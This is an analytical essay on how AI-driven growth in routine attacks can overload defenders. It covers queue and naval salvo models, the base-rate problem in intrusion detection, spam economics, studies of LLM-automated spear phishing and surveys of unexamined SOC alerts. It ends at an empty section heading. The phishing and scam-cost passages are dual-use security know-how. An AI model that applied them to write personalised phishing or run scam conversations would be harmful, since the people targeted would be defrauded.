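# Defender saturation: when AI multiplies routine attacks

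## New abilities, more attacks, and how a defence is overloaded

Defender saturation occurs when attacks, reports or alarms reach a defender faster than the defender can judge them, so the share of attacks caught falls as the number of attacks rises. The idea comes from military planning. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI can increase the harm attackers do, either by giving them new abilities or by letting them do familiar things far more often.

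Most worry about AI misuse concerns new abilities, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a system that has resisted every earlier attempt. The volume of attacks gets less attention, perhaps because each one looks ordinary. Scam emails, forged invoices and scans for outdated servers are routine attacks, meaning attacks by a known method that existing defences can stop if a person or an automated system examines them in time. An analyst who can recognise a forged invoice at a glance may still not reach it in time if thousands of others are waiting.

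### Volume first or capability first

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has emphasised the volume of attacks for nearly three years. In January 2024, its *Impact of AI on cyber threat* forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. Its May 2025 successor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to study victims, look for software flaws, trick people into giving access, write basic malware and sort through stolen data. The NCSC thought it highly likely that this would lead to more intrusions, with greater impact, by improving existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors". It thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before the end of the period.

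For most of 2026, the predicted rise in attacks was not observed. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and use long-tolerated weaknesses at scale. Experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

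Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers gained speed, exhaustive searching and low cost.

This states the volume view clearly, but it is not evidence of saturation, because a rise in attacks does not show how many of them defenders caught. NCSC added that the activity was noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of it. Martin's account does not include the number of incidents.

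The case for putting capability first rests on attacks that need to succeed only once. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper on how AI abilities spread as computing gets cheaper, argues that some uses of AI may favour attackers even when defenders have better models and more of them. For example, a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody developed with a weaker model. The paper therefore treats biotechnology as a field where the spread of models could pose an unacceptable risk. Extra staff to examine incoming items would not help much against such an agent if nobody could treat it.

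NCSC, too, expects AI to do more than increase the number of attacks. In its 2025 assessment, the agency called AI-assisted discovery of software flaws the most significant development to come, and it expected skilled attackers to get better at finding zero-days, flaws that have no fix yet. In December 2026 it published Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, whose title and opening line emphasise the progress of frontier models.

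The two views conflict less than they seem to. A model that is newly good at finding flaws may help one skilled group discover one that nobody knew about, and may also help a thousand unskilled people quickly find servers that are missing last year's update. Because the same ability can produce both a new kind of attack and many routine ones, it makes sense to classify an attack by what the defender faces, not by how capable the model is.

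### The claim and its test

Saturation is a stronger claim than "more attacks, more harm", and it can turn out false. Suppose *a* attacks arrive in some period, the defender catches a share *s* of them, and each attack that gets through does harm *h*. Total harm is then

*h* × *a* × (1 − *s*).

The saturation claim is that harm grows faster than the number of attacks because the share caught falls under the load. If *s* stays constant, harm grows in proportion to attacks. A bank that catches 99% of fraud attempts suffers 10 frauds from 1,000 attempts and 20 from 2,000. But if its catch rate falls to 95% as attempts double, it suffers 100 frauds, which is ten times the original harm from twice the attacks.

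A defender's catch rate can fall because there are too many attacks to examine properly, or because the attacks have become harder to recognise, which AI may well cause too. The evidence would point to saturation if attacks of the same quality got through more often, and the extra ones that got through had been examined too late, in a hurry or not at all. If attacks that were examined properly also got through at a higher rate, then the attackers have improved, and their new abilities explain at least part of the fall.

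More attacks can raise the chance of a breach even if the defence is just as likely to stop each one, as in the breach formula in *Defense in Depth* (2019). A rising chance of a breach is therefore not enough to show that a defence is overloaded.

### A queue close to its limit

A simple queue model shows how load affects a defence. A team's capacity, *c*, is the number of items it can judge properly in a day, and the arrival rate, *a*, is the number that reach it in a day. Suppose items arrive at random, independently of one another, and the time each one takes also varies at random, with most of them quick and a few slow. If *a* is below *c*, the average time from an item's arrival to a finished judgement is 1/(*c* − *a*) days.

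For a team that works round the clock and can judge 100 items a day, this gives:

| Arrivals a day | Average delay | Average number of items on hand |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days (72 minutes) | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days (nearly 5 hours) | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 120 | no stable average | grows by 20 a day |

The middle column tends to surprise people. When arrivals rise by about a quarter, from 80 to 99, the delay goes up twentyfold, even though the team can still in principle judge everything. This happens because a team cannot save unused capacity from quiet hours for busy ones. When a cluster of items comes in, a queue forms, and with spare capacity for only one item a day, the team takes a very long time to clear it. A team at 99% of capacity is therefore already failing against any attack that does its damage within hours, and a manager who checks only whether everything eventually gets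 judged would miss this.

The formula stops applying past 100 arrivals a day. At 120 a day, the backlog of unjudged items reaches 600 after a month, and an item that joins the end of the line waits six days. The team still judges 100 items a day, which is its limit, but this is a smaller share of what arrives. If items lose their value before anyone reaches them, one in six in effect goes unexamined.

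How much harm follows depends on which one in six. Triage determines this. It is the first judgement of whether an item is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it. If triage is good, the team leaves the trivial items until last and an overload does little harm, but this protection fails if attackers can make a serious item look trivial. Triage also takes time, so a flood of items can use up the team's capacity to sort them.

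Teams also respond in ways the formula leaves out. They close old items unread, raise the threshold for reviewing an item, or spend two minutes on each item where they used to spend ten. Spending less time per item appears in the statistics as higher capacity, which is why the definition of *c* includes the word "properly".

### Twenty interceptors and forty missiles

Military planners faced a harsher form of the problem, because defenders cannot put off dealing with an incoming missile. In the Second World War, the RAF sent its bombers through German air defences in a dense stream, with more aircraft at once than the fighters in that sector could intercept. During the Cold War, the US Navy expected Soviet forces to try something similar with missiles against its aircraft carriers. This tactic is called a saturation attack.

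Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, set out simple equations for such a fight. Force A has *A* ships, each of which fires *α* well-aimed missiles. Force B has *B* ships, each of which can shoot down *b₃* missiles and goes out of action after *b₁* hits. The number of B's ships that A's salvo puts out of action is

(*αA* − *b₃B*) / *b₁*,

with a floor at zero, since a defence cannot do better than lose nothing, and a ceiling at *B*. Hughes assumes that the defence stops every accurate missile until it is saturated, and that after this point every accurate missile hits.

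If ten ships can each shoot down two missiles, together they can stop 20. Suppose also that each ship can survive one hit but not a second. A salvo of 15 missiles then does no damage. A salvo of 25 scores five hits, enough to disable two and a half ships, and a salvo of 40 scores 20 hits, enough to disable all ten. Increasing the salvo from 25 to 40 adds 60% more missiles but does four times the damage, even though the missiles themselves are no better.

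Damage rises much faster than attacks only when attacks are slightly over the defence's limit. Suppose the defence can still intercept only 20 missiles, but the target is large enough to absorb any number of hits. If 400 missiles are fired, 380 hit, and if 800 are fired, 780 hit, so doubling the attack only slightly more than doubles the damage. The clearest evidence for saturation should therefore come from the period when a defence first ran out of capacity. In a defence that has been far over its limit for years, harm will again rise nearly in proportion to attacks, and a researcher who looked only at recent data might conclude that saturation had never happened.

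Hughes later added a multiplier between 0 and 1 for the defenders' alertness. If it drops to 0.7, the same ten ships stop 14 missiles instead of 20, and a salvo of 15, which they could previously stop completely, now scores a hit. A smaller attack can therefore overload defenders who are tired or distracted.

In at least one worked-out case, doubling the number of ships can offset a doubling of every other attribute at once. *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995) shows that if each ship on one side can fire twice as many missiles as an enemy ship, shoot down twice as many and take twice as many hits, the enemy still reaches parity with twice as many ships. This result should not be applied directly to email fraud.

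Real defences are less predictable than these equations. Hughes offered them for exploring how different factors affect a fight, and thought they had almost no power to predict a battle. Actual interceptions involve luck, so some missiles get through even when an attack is below the threshold, and some fail when it is above. Armstrong added this luck to the model in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat*. He found that the average number of surviving ships was usually about the same as without it, but that the average alone could be highly misleading. A defender near the limit may have a reassuring average and still face a fair chance of disaster on any particular day.

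Most of the defences that AI might overload fall somewhere between the queue and the salvo. A report of a software flaw can sit in a queue for a week and still be useful. A fraudulent payment is more like the missile, because identifying it after the money has gone doesn't prevent the loss.

### When most alarms are false

Everything incoming in a missile attack is hostile, but almost nothing in an inbox or a network log is, which considerably changes the calculation of when a defence is overloaded.

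Suppose an apparently excellent detector scans a million events, of which 10 are hostile. It catches 90% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, so it raises 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The valid share, the fraction of flagged events that are hostile, is a little under 1%. Nearly all the work the detector creates for its human operators is checking harmless events.

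This is the base-rate problem, which Axelsson (2000) worked out for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a few dozen users, one security officer, and 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If the officer tolerates 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector never misses an intrusion. To make two-thirds of them real, the detector must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless event in 100,000. The false-alarm rate limits the system much more than the detection rate does. At that strict false-alarm rate, a detector that finds only 70% of intrusions still gives alarms that are right 58% of the time.

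False positives, harmless items flagged as attacks, use up defenders' capacity. They also wear people down, and the resulting decline in attention and accuracy is called alert fatigue. Axelsson had no experiments from computer security to draw on, so he used research on control rooms in power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Although this evidence comes from other fields, it suggests, like Hughes's alertness multiplier, that capacity shrinks under load.

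Suppose the team has time to check only 500 of the detector's roughly 1,000 alerts and picks them at random. On average, it finds about 4.5 of the ten attacks and misses 5.5. If AI then helps attackers launch 100 attacks instead of ten, the total number of alerts rises only to about 1,090, because most are still false alarms. The team, still checking 500 alerts, finds 41 attacks and misses 59. Misses have therefore grown by a factor of 10.6, only slightly more than the tenfold rise in attacks.

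Suppose instead that the attacks stay at ten and the harmless traffic doubles. The alerts double to about 2,000, so the team reaches only a quarter of them. It misses nearly eight attacks, and the harm rises by 40%.

Where real attacks are a tiny part of what a team looks at, adding junk overloads the team much more effectively than adding attacks. AI can supply junk too, including decoys, worthless reports and plausible fakes from people who may not mean any harm. A count of attacks alone would leave this junk out, so arrivals have to include everything the team has to judge.

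### Whether capacity keeps up

Every example so far holds the defender's capacity fixed while arrivals grow, but defenders have AI too. If arrivals and capacity both double, the share that goes unexamined does not rise, and the saturation claim fails.

Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both sides put more into a conflict. In their simple models, of ground invasions and of attacks that exploit software flaws, growth favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough. Their essay in War on the Rocks explains the software case. If both sides can find more flaws, the attacker at first gains, by finding ones that the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds every flaw there is to find, and the attacker has nothing left to use. (Confusingly, Garfinkel and Dafoe call this last stage "defensive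 saturation", by which they mean a defender who has covered every gap. In the naval sense it is the defender who is swamped.)

The result depends on defenders making the investment. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, calls it a trivial conclusion that an attacker who invests something beats a defender who invests nothing. Many organisations are in that defender's position. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and expected a divide between systems that keep pace and a large proportion that do not. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could.

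This seems right as far as it goes, but it concerns defenders in general, and saturation happens to a particular team with a particular inbox. An email provider can add computers to its filters in an afternoon. A volunteer who maintains a piece of free software in the evenings cannot add evenings. Whether *a* has outrun *c* is therefore something to find out case by case, with five questions:

1. **Arrivals.** How many items reach the defender in a given time, counting false alarms and junk as well as attacks, and how fast has that number grown? How much of the growth is due to AI is a further matter, for which the measure is volume uplift: the number of attacks made with AI divided by the number that attackers would have made without it.

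2. **Capacity.** How many items can the defender judge properly in the same time? Software may do some of the judging, in which case the figure that matters is usually the capacity of the people who handle what the software passes on.

3. **Valid share.** What fraction of the flagged or reported items turns out to be real? A fall in this number can overload a team even while attacks hold steady.

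4. **Unexamined share.** What fraction does nobody judge, or judge only after it has stopped mattering? Where the defender keeps no record of this, the size and age of the backlog give a rough idea.

5. **Resulting harm.** What did the missed items cost, in money, in break-ins or in injury to people, and did that cost grow faster than the number of attacks? A long backlog cannot answer this by itself, since it may consist almost entirely of items that would have done nothing.

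## Email spam: high volume handled by automatic filters

Email spam is the oldest case of cheap mass attack, and defenders largely kept up with it. By 2008, spammers were sending more than 120 billion messages a day, according to an estimate cited in a detailed study of the spam trade published that year. People could have read only a small fraction of those messages, and email stayed usable because software did nearly all the filtering.

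### Twelve million messages for one sale

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured what spam earns by infiltrating Storm, a botnet, which is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. The researchers changed the links in some of Storm's outgoing spam so that anyone who clicked landed on a harmless imitation of the advertised site.

Over 26 days, the infected machines addressed 347.6 million of these messages to potential customers of an online pharmacy. About 82.7 million reached a mail server. The campaign led to 10,522 visits to the site, and 28 people tried to buy something, one for every 12.4 million messages addressed.

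Those 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, according to an extract from the study in Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam*. Hired spammers at the time charged just under $80 per million messages, so delivery at that rate would have cost nearly $28,000. The campaign could therefore be profitable only for a sender with much cheaper delivery, such as the people who ran the botnet. The researchers handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so if the rest produced sales at the same rate, the pharmacy campaign took in around $7,000 a day.

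Sending spam costs so little that spammers continue even when filters block most of their messages. Kanich and colleagues note that filters had led spammers to vary their wording and send even more. Much of the volume was thus a response to the filters.

Keeping up with spam was also expensive. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $100 of cost for every dollar of revenue. Rao and Reiley thought the cost would have been much higher if firms had not invested in anti-spam technology.

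### Why scammers also pay for false positives

In some scams, such as those promising a share of a dead general's fortune, the fraudster has to correspond with everyone who answers, often for weeks. Most people who answer never send any money. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats those who don't pay as the attacker's false positives.

Suppose a fraction *d* of the people who reply will eventually pay. Each one who does yields a net gain, and each one who does not wastes the cost of a conversation. Answering everyone is profitable only if

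*d* > cost / (gain + cost).

If a conversation costs $20 of the scammer's time and a victim yields $1,980, at least one replier in 100 has to pay for the scam to break even. A plausible opening email can make the scam unprofitable by attracting sensible people who reply, ask questions and then drop out. An absurd one gets fewer replies, but the people who reply are more gullible. Herley argues that this is why scammers keep using such a worn-out story. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries.

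Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. The catalogue may be full of failed attempts by beginners who copied an easy format, while a few scammers with better stories make most of the money. This is a fair objection to Herley's explanation of the Nigerian story, but conversations still take effort, which limits how many people a scammer can pursue.

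AI could lower that cost considerably. If a language model handles the correspondence for 20 cents instead of $20, the scammer breaks even when about one replier in 10,000 pays. The scammer then has much less reason to put sensible people off, and can switch to a believable story that catches more victims. Without the implausible story, the opening message is harder for filters and recipients to recognise as a scam.

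It would also weaken Herley's proposed defence of wasting scammers' time with fake victims. In Herley's model, making real victims ten times rarer among the targets can cut the number a scammer finds by a factor of 1,000. Defenders can automate this too, and *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a system that uses a language model to keep scammers talking. But if the scammer is also using a language model, keeping it talking does the scammer little damage. The scammer's remaining costs are mostly in recruiting and managing the people who move money out of victims' bank accounts.

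### How a filter judges a message

Mail providers generally start with the checks that use the fewest resources. When a machine connects to deliver a message, the receiving server looks up the machine's internet address to see whether it has sent spam before. The server can then refuse a known spammer before receiving any of the message's text. One blocklist in 2008 held four to six million addresses of machines that had sent mail to spamtraps, which are accounts that exist only to catch spam. Hotmail rejected most of Storm's messages at this stage, whereas Gmail accepted many of them and filed them as junk later.

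Authentication comes next. The owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (a standard called SPF) and add a cryptographic signature to each message (DKIM). A third standard, DMARC, lets the owner publish instructions for handling mail that uses the domain's name but fails these checks. Together, these standards make it hard to forge a bank's exact address, but they don't stop a criminal from registering a lookalike domain and authenticating it correctly.

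The filter then compares the message with known spam. It can reduce the text to a short fingerprint that changes little when a few words change, and check links and attachments against lists of known malicious ones. Once a few recipients have reported a message, the provider can remove copies of it from other inboxes.

Finally, a classifier estimates from the words themselves how likely the message is to be spam. The classic version uses Bayes' rule, which combines separate pieces of evidence into a single probability. Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so that the odds start at 1 to 1, and a message arrives that reads "Claim your prize before Thursday". From past mail, the filter has these figures for its three most informative words:

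| Word | Spam containing it | Legitimate mail containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 8% | 0.2% | 40 |
| claim | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Thursday | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 40 × 6 × 0.2 = 48, so the odds are 48 to 1 and the probability of spam is 98%. A provider that junks everything above 95% would junk this message. The method works well enough to be useful, even though it wrongly treats the words as independent ("claim" and "prize" tend to appear together).

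Now suppose the spammer writes "Your parcel arrives Thursday", and "parcel" is only twice as common in spam as in other mail. The odds fall to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to 1, a 29% probability of spam, and the message passes. But if it goes to a million people and many report it, the filter raises its ratio for "parcel" and the wording soon stops getting through.

Together these checks were very effective against Storm. Kanich and colleagues had the botnet send messages to their own test accounts, and about seven in 100,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, fewer than two at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. These figures come from one campaign over a few weeks, and the researchers warn against using them to rank the providers.

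### How much spam AI now writes

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran et al., 2025) estimates that AI was writing about half of spam by April 2025. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, studied malicious and unsolicited emails sent from February 2022 onwards. They assumed that people had written every email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the share of those emails that a detector attributed to AI gave them its false positive rate.

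Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) found that AI generated 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise emails, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment. The AI-written emails were more formal than human-written ones and had fewer mistakes, but they conveyed no more urgency. Some appeared to be reworded versions of one another. Attackers seemed to be using AI to polish their English and test different wordings while keeping the same tactics.

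These percentages describe who wrote the spam. They don't measure any increase in volume, since they would be the same if the total had doubled or halved. They also don't show how much AI-written mail gets past filters, because the sample consisted of emails that Barracuda had already caught. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reported that Asaf Cidon of Columbia, who co-authored the analysis, did not find the 51% worrying as long as the spam remained text.

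Figures from 2026 are higher but harder to interpret. Teiss' *Hackers using AI to generate phishing emails at scale, says Kaseya* puts the share of phishing emails "containing AI-generated content" at more than 83%, but that could include a message with one sentence polished by AI. Kaseya, the security company behind the report, took the number from other industry research, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*.

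Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year* reports that filters caught one phishing email every 19 seconds in 2025, compared with one every 42 seconds in 2024, according to Cofense, another security company. The 2025 rate is about 4,500 emails a day, so Cofense was evidently counting only a tiny part of the world's phishing. The rise could reflect more attacks, more customers or better detection, and these can't be told apart from the count alone.

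### What AI adds to a phishing email

Phishing emails try to trick the recipient into clicking a link, giving up a password or sending money. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024) explains that criminals used to have two options. They could send everyone the same message, which took little effort but rarely worked, or they could use spear phishing, researching each target and writing a personal message, which worked well but took a lot of time.

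AI-written phishing emails had mixed results in early experiments. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test on 112 people in which 30–44% clicked on emails written by GPT, compared with 69–79% for emails that followed an expert method and 19–28% for generic phishing. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) found AI-written and human-written messages about equally effective in a large organisation.

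More recent work has also automated the research on each target. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 people. Of those sent fully automated personalized emails, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for control emails. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues estimate that automation can make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. But each group had only about 25 people, so one person's click changes a result by about four percentage points.

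*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports less dramatic results from a much larger trial, which targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Starting from an email address, the software searched the web, summarised what it found about the person, chose a plausible sender and wrote a message. Each message took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents. About 10% of recipients clicked. A senior researcher wrote another 100 emails by hand, at seven minutes each, and 24% of those recipients clicked.

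Generic emails had a click rate of about 4%, so the researchers conclude that AI personalisation nearly tripled the rate. That probably overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the software had found nothing online, and those employees clicked less. Only people with some public information got personal messages. Among them, the generic AI-written email had a click rate of between 5.6% and 7.6%, in groups of roughly 100, so personalisation seems to have raised clicks by a factor of one and a half to two. On the other hand, the researchers used small models that ran on their own hardware and had to warn all the employees in advance, so a criminal with a better model would probably get more clicks.

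Three cents is cheap for a personal email, but it is more than 370 times the 2008 price of delivering a bulk message. Personalising all of Storm's pharmacy mail at that rate would have cost over $10 million. Personalised email therefore suits attackers who expect to make far more from each victim than a pill seller does.

### Why volume alone did not win

Checking one more email for spam costs a provider almost nothing. If spam doubles, the provider can add computers before a backlog forms.

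Bulk messages also resemble one another. A campaign of a million emails gives the filter a million chances to detect the same links, servers or wording, and one recipient's report helps protect the rest. Extra copies can therefore raise the share caught, whereas saturation would lower it.

Most mistakes are cheap, too. Someone who finds an advertisement for pills in the inbox deletes it in a second or two, and a legitimate newsletter that lands in the junk folder is usually still there a week later. The provider can let software settle doubtful cases without asking a person. (Senders who flood an inbox to hide one important message break this rule.)

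### Which of these conditions personal messages weaken

Low-cost automatic filtering still mostly works against AI-written email. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, to classify 381 emails, and it got 97.25% right with no false positives. Older techniques may also still work. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector trained only on traditional phishing and harmless mail that scored 91% on a combined measure of precision and detection when tested on 333 AI-written spear-phishing emails.

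But a perfect record on a few hundred emails is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. Even if all 381 had been legitimate, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.8%. At that rate, a company that receives 50,000 genuine emails a day would lose 400 of them to the filter, which is Axelsson's base-rate problem again. A provider that runs a large model on every message also pays to process all the harmless mail, while the attacker pays only for the attacks. Providers can reduce this cost by using the large model only on messages that cheaper checks leave in doubt.

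Personalisation reduces the resemblance between messages even more. The university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 phishing emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on it, perhaps partly because the links led to a harmless training page rather than a malicious site. The emails shared a small set of sender names that a filter could have learned to block, but an attacker can vary those too, at some cost. *AI-Powered Phishing Accelerated to One Attack Every 19 Seconds in 2025* (Apostol, 2026) reports that in Cofense's 2025 data, 76% of the web addresses used for initial infection and 82% of the malicious files were unique. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that 18% of malicious emails were conversational. Such messages may contain no link or file.

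In 2008, the Storm botnet was already generating a different text for each address by filling templates from lists of words, and filters handled it. AI can vary the whole message, including its subject and the supposed sender's reason for writing.

By the test set out earlier, the university filter failed because the attacks had become harder to recognise, not because it was saturated. It had time to check each message but classified nearly all of them as harmless, and it would presumably have done the same if only ten had arrived.

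How much harm a filtering mistake does depends on what the sender wants. In the second quarter of 2026, criminals who used business email compromise to request wire transfers sought an average of $61,732 per attempt, according to *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing. The number of such attacks rose by 88% from the previous quarter. Actual losses may be far smaller than the sums requested, but missing one such email can clearly cost more than missing a great many advertisements. Blocking a supplier's real invoice is also harmful, so a company cannot simply make its filter stricter.

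People have to judge the emails that the filter lets through. The recipient does this first, then perhaps a colleague who approves payments, and then the security team, because companies ask employees to report anything suspicious (as Barracuda recommends). When the emails no longer resemble each other, people have to do work that software used to save them. If 200 employees report copies of the same email, an analyst can investigate it once, in perhaps ten minutes, and delete the rest. If they report 200 different emails, investigating each one as carefully takes more than 33 hours, and some of the reports will be about genuine mail.

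## Security alerts that analysts never open

The security team that receives employees' reports of suspicious emails works in a security operations centre (SOC). It also has to judge alerts, which software raises when activity on a computer or network matches a rule. In industry surveys from 2026, SOCs leave between a quarter and two-thirds of their alerts uninvestigated, but it is much less clear how many of those alerts matter.

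### One alert, from sensor to analyst

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the security operations center of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois with more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine.

At 3:42 a.m. on 10 November 2021, an attacker found a database on the centre's network with a username that had no password. No alert went off. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files, and the server began scanning outside machines, 250 of them within five seconds. Zeek, the program that monitors the network, matched the traffic to a rule against rapid scanning, and the first alert reached the SOC. The break-in set off another 1,100 alerts over the next three and a half hours. At 7:11 an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off, and about an hour later the team confirmed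 that one of the files was malicious.

An attack can be missed at any step from detection to response. The sensor may not detect it, or someone may have switched off the rule that would have matched it. Many SOCs collect alerts in a SIEM, a program that combines data from different tools and helps rank what it finds. Analysts may never open the alerts with a low rating. An important alert may wait in the queue until the damage is done, or the analyst who opens it may mistake it for something harmless. In many SOCs, a first-tier analyst either closes an alert or escalates it to more experienced colleagues, who then have to act on it.

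### The alarm at Target

The best-known case of an ignored alert is the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts that Target installed a $1.6 million malware detector a few months before thieves broke into its network. The detector found the malware that the thieves were using to steal card data, and Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function. The thieves took 40 million card records.

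*Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity*, a guide from Vectra AI, which sells detection software, blames analysts for missing Target's alert among thousands of others that day. That explanation doesn't fit well, and Target is a poor example of an unopened alert, because one team had already picked the alert out and passed it on. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that Target's staff in Minneapolis may have been sceptical of the warning. If so, the problem was distrust of alarms, which false positives tend to cause, and more analysts might not have helped.

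### Why the surveys disagree

In a Ponemon Institute survey of 649 IT and security practitioners in North America, respondents' organisations investigated only 37% of alerts, leaving 63% uninvestigated, CIO Dive reports. The survey was conducted for Crogl, which sells AI for security operations. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that the average organisation leaves only 28% uninvestigated, based on a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. The research firm ViB ran that survey for Prophet Security, which sells a similar product to Crogl's. Vectra AI surveyed 1,450 practitioners and decision-makers worldwide, according to *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (TechIntelPro, 2026).

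| Survey | People asked | Alerts a day | Share neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon for Crogl | 649 | 4,330 on average | 63% not investigated |
| Vectra AI | 1,450 | 2,992 on average | 63% not addressed |
| ViB for Prophet Security | 250 | about 100 (median), nearly 1,000 (mean) | 22% (median), 28% (mean) not investigated |

All three sponsors benefit if buyers think people cannot keep up with alerts, and the figures are what respondents said about their own organisations. But sponsorship doesn't explain the gap between 28% and 63%, since Prophet and Crogl have the same interest in a high number.

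More likely, the respondents meant different things by "investigate". The average organisation in the Ponemon survey has seven people to manage its alerts, according to TechSpective. Investigating 37% of 4,330 daily alerts means about 1,600 a day, or 229 per person. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves about two minutes for each alert. Prophet's respondents said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. At that rate, 1,600 alerts a day would require 250 people. The Ponemon respondents must have been counting something much quicker, perhaps a glance at the details.

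Prophet's figures describe a smaller and slower operation. If the median organisation gets 100 alerts a day and investigates 78 of them, at the median 45 minutes each, the work takes about 58 hours, which seven or eight people could do in a day.

Prophet's 28% is an average across companies, so it could be accurate even if most of the world's alerts go unopened. Suppose nine small companies get 100 alerts a day each and neglect 20% of them, while one large company gets 9,100 and neglects 65%. The average company neglects 24.5% of its alerts, but 61% of all the alerts go uninvestigated.

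SOCs can also reduce their count of uninvestigated alerts by generating fewer alerts. In Prophet's survey, 40% of respondents had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate what it flagged. An attack that would have matched a disabled rule then produces no alert, so it is missing from the count.

### How many neglected alerts were real attacks

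Sixty percent of Prophet's respondents said an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved "material". Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes these as alerts that became material incidents. Kohgadai uses a weaker definition, under which an alert counted if it *risked* exposing customer data, taking systems down or disrupting the business, so some of these alerts may have done no harm.

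The 60% is also a share of respondents, not of alerts. A company that gets 1,000 alerts a day and neglects 28% of them neglects about 100,000 a year. If three of those turned out to be material, the company would be in the highest group in the survey, the 34% who reported three or more cases in 12 months. Among organisations with more than 5,000 employees, 46% reported three or more, compared with 13% of the smallest organisations. The larger organisations' teams may be more overloaded, or they may have more alerts to neglect.

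Intezer sells AI triage software that investigates every alert from its customers' tools, including those that analysts would usually skip. In *Alert fatigue is costing you*, Schonberg (2026) reports that in the company's analysis of more than 25 million alerts, nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts that the tools had labelled low-severity or informational. Schonberg concludes that ignoring such alerts is no longer defensible.

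The same figure can also support ignoring low-severity alerts. If 1% of incidents began with low-severity alerts, the other 99% began with higher-rated ones. A team that ignored every low-severity alert and examined the rest properly would still find nearly all the incidents, which is good triage for an overloaded team.

Schonberg estimates that an organisation that gets 450,000 alerts misses about 50 threats a year. If those 50 are 1% of its incidents, the organisation has about 5,000 confirmed incidents a year, or nearly 14 a day, and most of them can hardly be serious breaches. Schonberg also reports that 1.9% of low-severity and informational alerts on endpoints (laptops, servers and similar devices) were real incidents, which would mean 1,900 for every 100,000 such alerts. Unlike the 1%, this is a share of alerts, so a team can use it to estimate what it would find by opening the alerts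 it now ignores.

### What the alerts were about

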